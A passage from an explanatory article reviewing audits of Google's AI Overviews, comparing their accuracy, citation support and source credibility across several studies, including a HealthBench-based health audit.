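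Two answers can be inconsistent without either being wrong. Only 1.8% of the pairs were flat contradictions, such as opposite advice on whether feta cheese is safe to eat in pregnancy (feta can carry listeria, which can cause a miscarriage). Another 18.7% gave numbers that didn't match, and the remaining 11.8% differed in other ways, such as how serious a risk was or whether to ask a doctor first. When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. So if all 32.3% were true contradictions, the average error rate of the two features on these questions would be at least 16%. If only the flat contradictions were, it could be as low as 0.9%. Google's claim that overviews and snippets are equally accurate could be true in either case.

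Hu and colleagues also found advice to consult a health professional in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. These low figures are a concern, but nobody has established which questions need such advice, and some, such as when babies start to crawl, do not. Using the word "safe" or "unsafe" in a query did not significantly tilt overviews towards that answer.

The page code also contained another 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and they agreed with the snippet on the same page only 31% of the time, compared with 67% for the visible ones. The hidden overviews often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. In this case, at least, Google seems to have withheld worse answers than it showed.

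In the most demanding test, from September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*) used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by physicians. A scheme might give seven points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or deduct eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 marked the overviews because there were too many criteria (41,180) to mark by hand. In a trial, it had agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another.

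The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, and lost most of the rest for leaving out content rather than for saying something false. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, and even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content. The appendicitis answer of May 2024 and the mushroom answer also left out needed content. The overviews did better on emergencies, where they referred people to care with suitable urgency in all but about 21 of 413 questions (94.9%).

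For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one. On an easier check, 93.4% met a general criterion that the answer contain no factual errors. But 28% of the overviews that met it also made one of the claims the physicians had warned about. A model grading for errors in general evidently misses some that it detects when given specific claims to check, which is a reason for caution about any audit that relies on a model's overall rating.

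HealthBench questions are much longer than normal searches, with a median of 31 words. The physicians wrote their scoring schemes for chatbots, which can reply at greater length, so a short overview was unlikely to score well on completeness. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the main analyses on single questions of 44 words or fewer, and their conclusions held.

### Does the linked page say so?

Links are meant to let readers check an answer, but they may also make readers less likely to check it. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which adding references made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were wrong or invented. How often the linked pages support the claims in an overview therefore matters a good deal.

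Three audits have measured how accurate or well supported AI Overviews are, with very different results. Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, break 7,491 overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. They counted 11.0% as unsupported. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim, such as one that an online ticket seller had tickets for the Coachella festival. For another 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. For example, one overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the moon, but the source said it would only loop around it. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

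Oumi found about a third of claims unsupported. It also reported that 56% of the correct answers in February 2026 linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October. Agnoli and colleagues found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements they could check.

| Queries | What counted as evidence | Statements supported | Overviews with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
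| Trending searches, spring 2026 | Full text of any readable cited page | 89.0% | 41.9% |
| SimpleQA questions, February 2026 | The passages that the links pointed to | 67% | 44% of the correct ones |
| Health questions, September 2026 | The pages cited for that statement | 47.1% (56.7% after correction) | Not reported |

Much of the apparent gap between 11% and 56% arises because the first figure is a share of claims and the second is a share of whole overviews. When Xu and colleagues counted whole overviews, 58% had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%. The rise from 37% to 56% might be partly because Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews, which have more chances to include an unsupported sentence. Oumi thinks Gemini 3 does hallucinate more often, but its post doesn't include a per-claim rate for Gemini 2.

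The studies' results still differ widely when claims are counted one by one, probably in large part because the studies had different rules for what counted as support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, even if it was worded more vaguely than the claim. Oumi checked only the passage each link pointed to, so a claim would fail if its support appeared two paragraphs further down. Agnoli and colleagues required the support to be on a page cited for that particular claim.

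The checking models differ as well. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a public model from Oumi, and compared it with human coders on 100 statements. The humans judged 67% of the statements supported, and the model judged 54% supported. Adjusting for the model's strictness raised the overall estimate of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a range of 45.3% to 68.6%. In the test by Xu and colleagues, Grok agreed with human coders on 98 of 100 claims, and both of its errors overstated the support for a claim.

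The health topic alone can't explain the difference, because health was the best-supported category among the trending queries, at 94.8%. But that figure comes from only 74 overviews, and a trending health query is usually far simpler than a patient's account of several symptoms. Nobody has run these methods on the same set of overviews, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the checking methods.

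In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. Overall, 9.4% of overviews had no citations, and the share was higher for the riskiest questions (17.6%) than for the least risky (6.4%). Aral and colleagues found that their Covid queries almost never produced an AI answer in 2024, but 66% did in 2025. Only half of those answers showed references, compared with 92% on other subjects. The researchers connect the increase in Covid answers with an executive order on free speech that Donald Trump signed on the first day of his second term. Two measurements a year apart can't establish that connection, especially since overviews were spreading to nearly every subject at the time.

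### How the largest audit would have scored the glue answer

Xu and colleagues calculated the 11.0% figure without text from Reddit, where the most famous error originated, or from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar sites, because these sites often require a login and block automated visitors. If an overview took a claim from a Reddit thread and no other cited page repeated it, they counted the claim as unsupported even if the thread supported it.

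Overviews that cited at least one such site contained 5,658 unsupported claims. If the missing pages supported every one of them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. So even under the most generous assumption possible, missing pages can't account for all the unsupported claims. The rate also includes some false alarms from weather searches, where the overview gave a live temperature and the page changed before the crawler reached it.

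The glue tip would have been hard for this method to catch. The model that split overviews into claims had instructions to leave out advice to the reader, so "add some glue to the sauce" would probably never have reached the checking stage. If it had, the tip would have counted as unsupported because the crawler would not have opened the Reddit thread. Had the crawler opened it, the tip would have counted as supported, since the commenter did recommend glue.

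The rock answer would have been among the 89% of claims that passed, because it matched its source. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their measure as one of faithfulness to sources. Their finding that 11% of claims were unsupported therefore doesn't mean that the other 89% were true.

### Are the cited sites trustworthy?

Two of the largest studies seem to contradict each other on the credibility of cited sources. Aral and colleagues collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries and graded the sources with Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of ratings for news sites. AI search cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings and gives Reuters 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. Sites cited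 in overviews averaged 0.732, and the other links on the same results page averaged 0.611.

They suggested that their finer scale might explain the disagreement. But when they repeated the comparison with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, overviews still came out well ahead, so the scale can't be the main reason.

A better explanation is that the teams compared the overviews with different sets of search results. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 for each overview, and half of them led to social media and video sites. Few people read that far down. The overviews' lead in credibility shrank from 0.110 to 0.034 when the researchers counted only the top ten links (here they averaged within each query), and it disappeared when they counted only the top five. The first link was more credible than the overview's sources, scoring 0.777 to their 0.740. Aral and colleagues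 gathered their results through a commercial search service. Grossman and colleagues used the same service and got only about nine ordinary results per query, so the 2.8 million results that Aral and colleagues gathered probably included far fewer social media links, which lower the average for traditional search.

Studies on health topics fit this pattern. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with the top five results and found the overviews' sources slightly worse on four of six standard criteria for health websites. Overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more hospitals and public health services. Hu and colleagues compared overviews with the traditional list of ten links and found that sites of low credibility, such as shops and social media, made up 17% of the overviews' sources and 35% of the ordinary links. Overviews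 therefore seem to cite better sites than the full list of ten links, but no better ones than the few results people used to click.

About 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of search results. These sites had slightly higher credibility scores than the others (0.757 versus 0.724), and only 3.4% of the links to them went to social platforms.

Xu and colleagues also found that user-generated content made up 14.2% of the links cited in overviews, compared with 49.9% for the page as a whole. Reddit accounted for 0.87%. In the SimpleQA test, however, Facebook was the second most cited source and Reddit the fourth. The queries may explain the difference, since a trending search about last night's match has much more news coverage to draw on than an obscure question about a museum. Facebook was cited in 7% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a difference too small to support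 much of a conclusion.

All these scores apply to whole websites or, at best, to pages. Every Reddit comment therefore gets the same score, whether it is a chef's advice or a joke. Many sites have no score at all, including those behind 40% of the overview links in the largest comparison. A small company's website with a copied satirical article would most likely have had none.

### Right answers with the wrong links

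The audits found little sign that better sources led to better-supported statements, or that better support led to more accurate answers. Xu and colleagues report that the quality of an overview's sources and the support for its claims were largely independent. In the SimpleQA test, accuracy improved while support got worse. Overviews that were both correct and fully supported made up 39% of the total in February 2026, down from about 54% in October, as implied by the published percentages (85% were correct, and 63% of those were fully supported).

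In the health audit, the share of supported statements in an overview had no relation to its score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the websites may be out of date, that the model may answer largely from what it learned in training, or that the system may write the answer first and then look for links that agree with it, which is consistent with Google's description of the process.

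Rough measurement may be part of the explanation. The study could check only about three and a half statements per overview, using a model that disagreed with humans a fifth of the time. That can hide a real connection, and a weak one (0.06) did appear on the shorter questions. Still, if links were the main thing keeping these answers accurate, the overviews without links should have been noticeably less accurate.

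### Jokes and rare queries

None of these audits included a set of questions whose best match on the web is satire, and none counted how often an overview repeated a joke. The overviews may now handle such pages well, but the published error rates don't measure this.

Studies neglect rare queries nearly as much. Xu and colleagues used trending searches and say that their results may not hold for unusual ones. Grossman and colleagues took real users' queries, and Hu and colleagues took baby and pregnancy questions, from a collection that leaves out infrequent searches to protect privacy. SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, but each has a documented correct answer, so none is like the question about rocks, where the system would have to reject the premise or show no summary.

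Overviews about food, like the glue answer, have hardly been tested either. Of the 55,393 trending queries, 289 were about food and drink, and 71 of those produced an overview.

Even a good result on an odd query would apply only at the time of the test, because overviews change. When Xu and colleagues entered the same query on different days, Google nearly always made the same decision about whether to show an overview, but only 0.06% of the repeated overviews had identical wording, and most of the links changed. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews changed more than ordinary results when they ran the same query twice or altered its wording slightly. The closest thing to a recent test of a data void is the BBC reporter's page about an invented hot dog championship. Google failed that test, which covered only one query.
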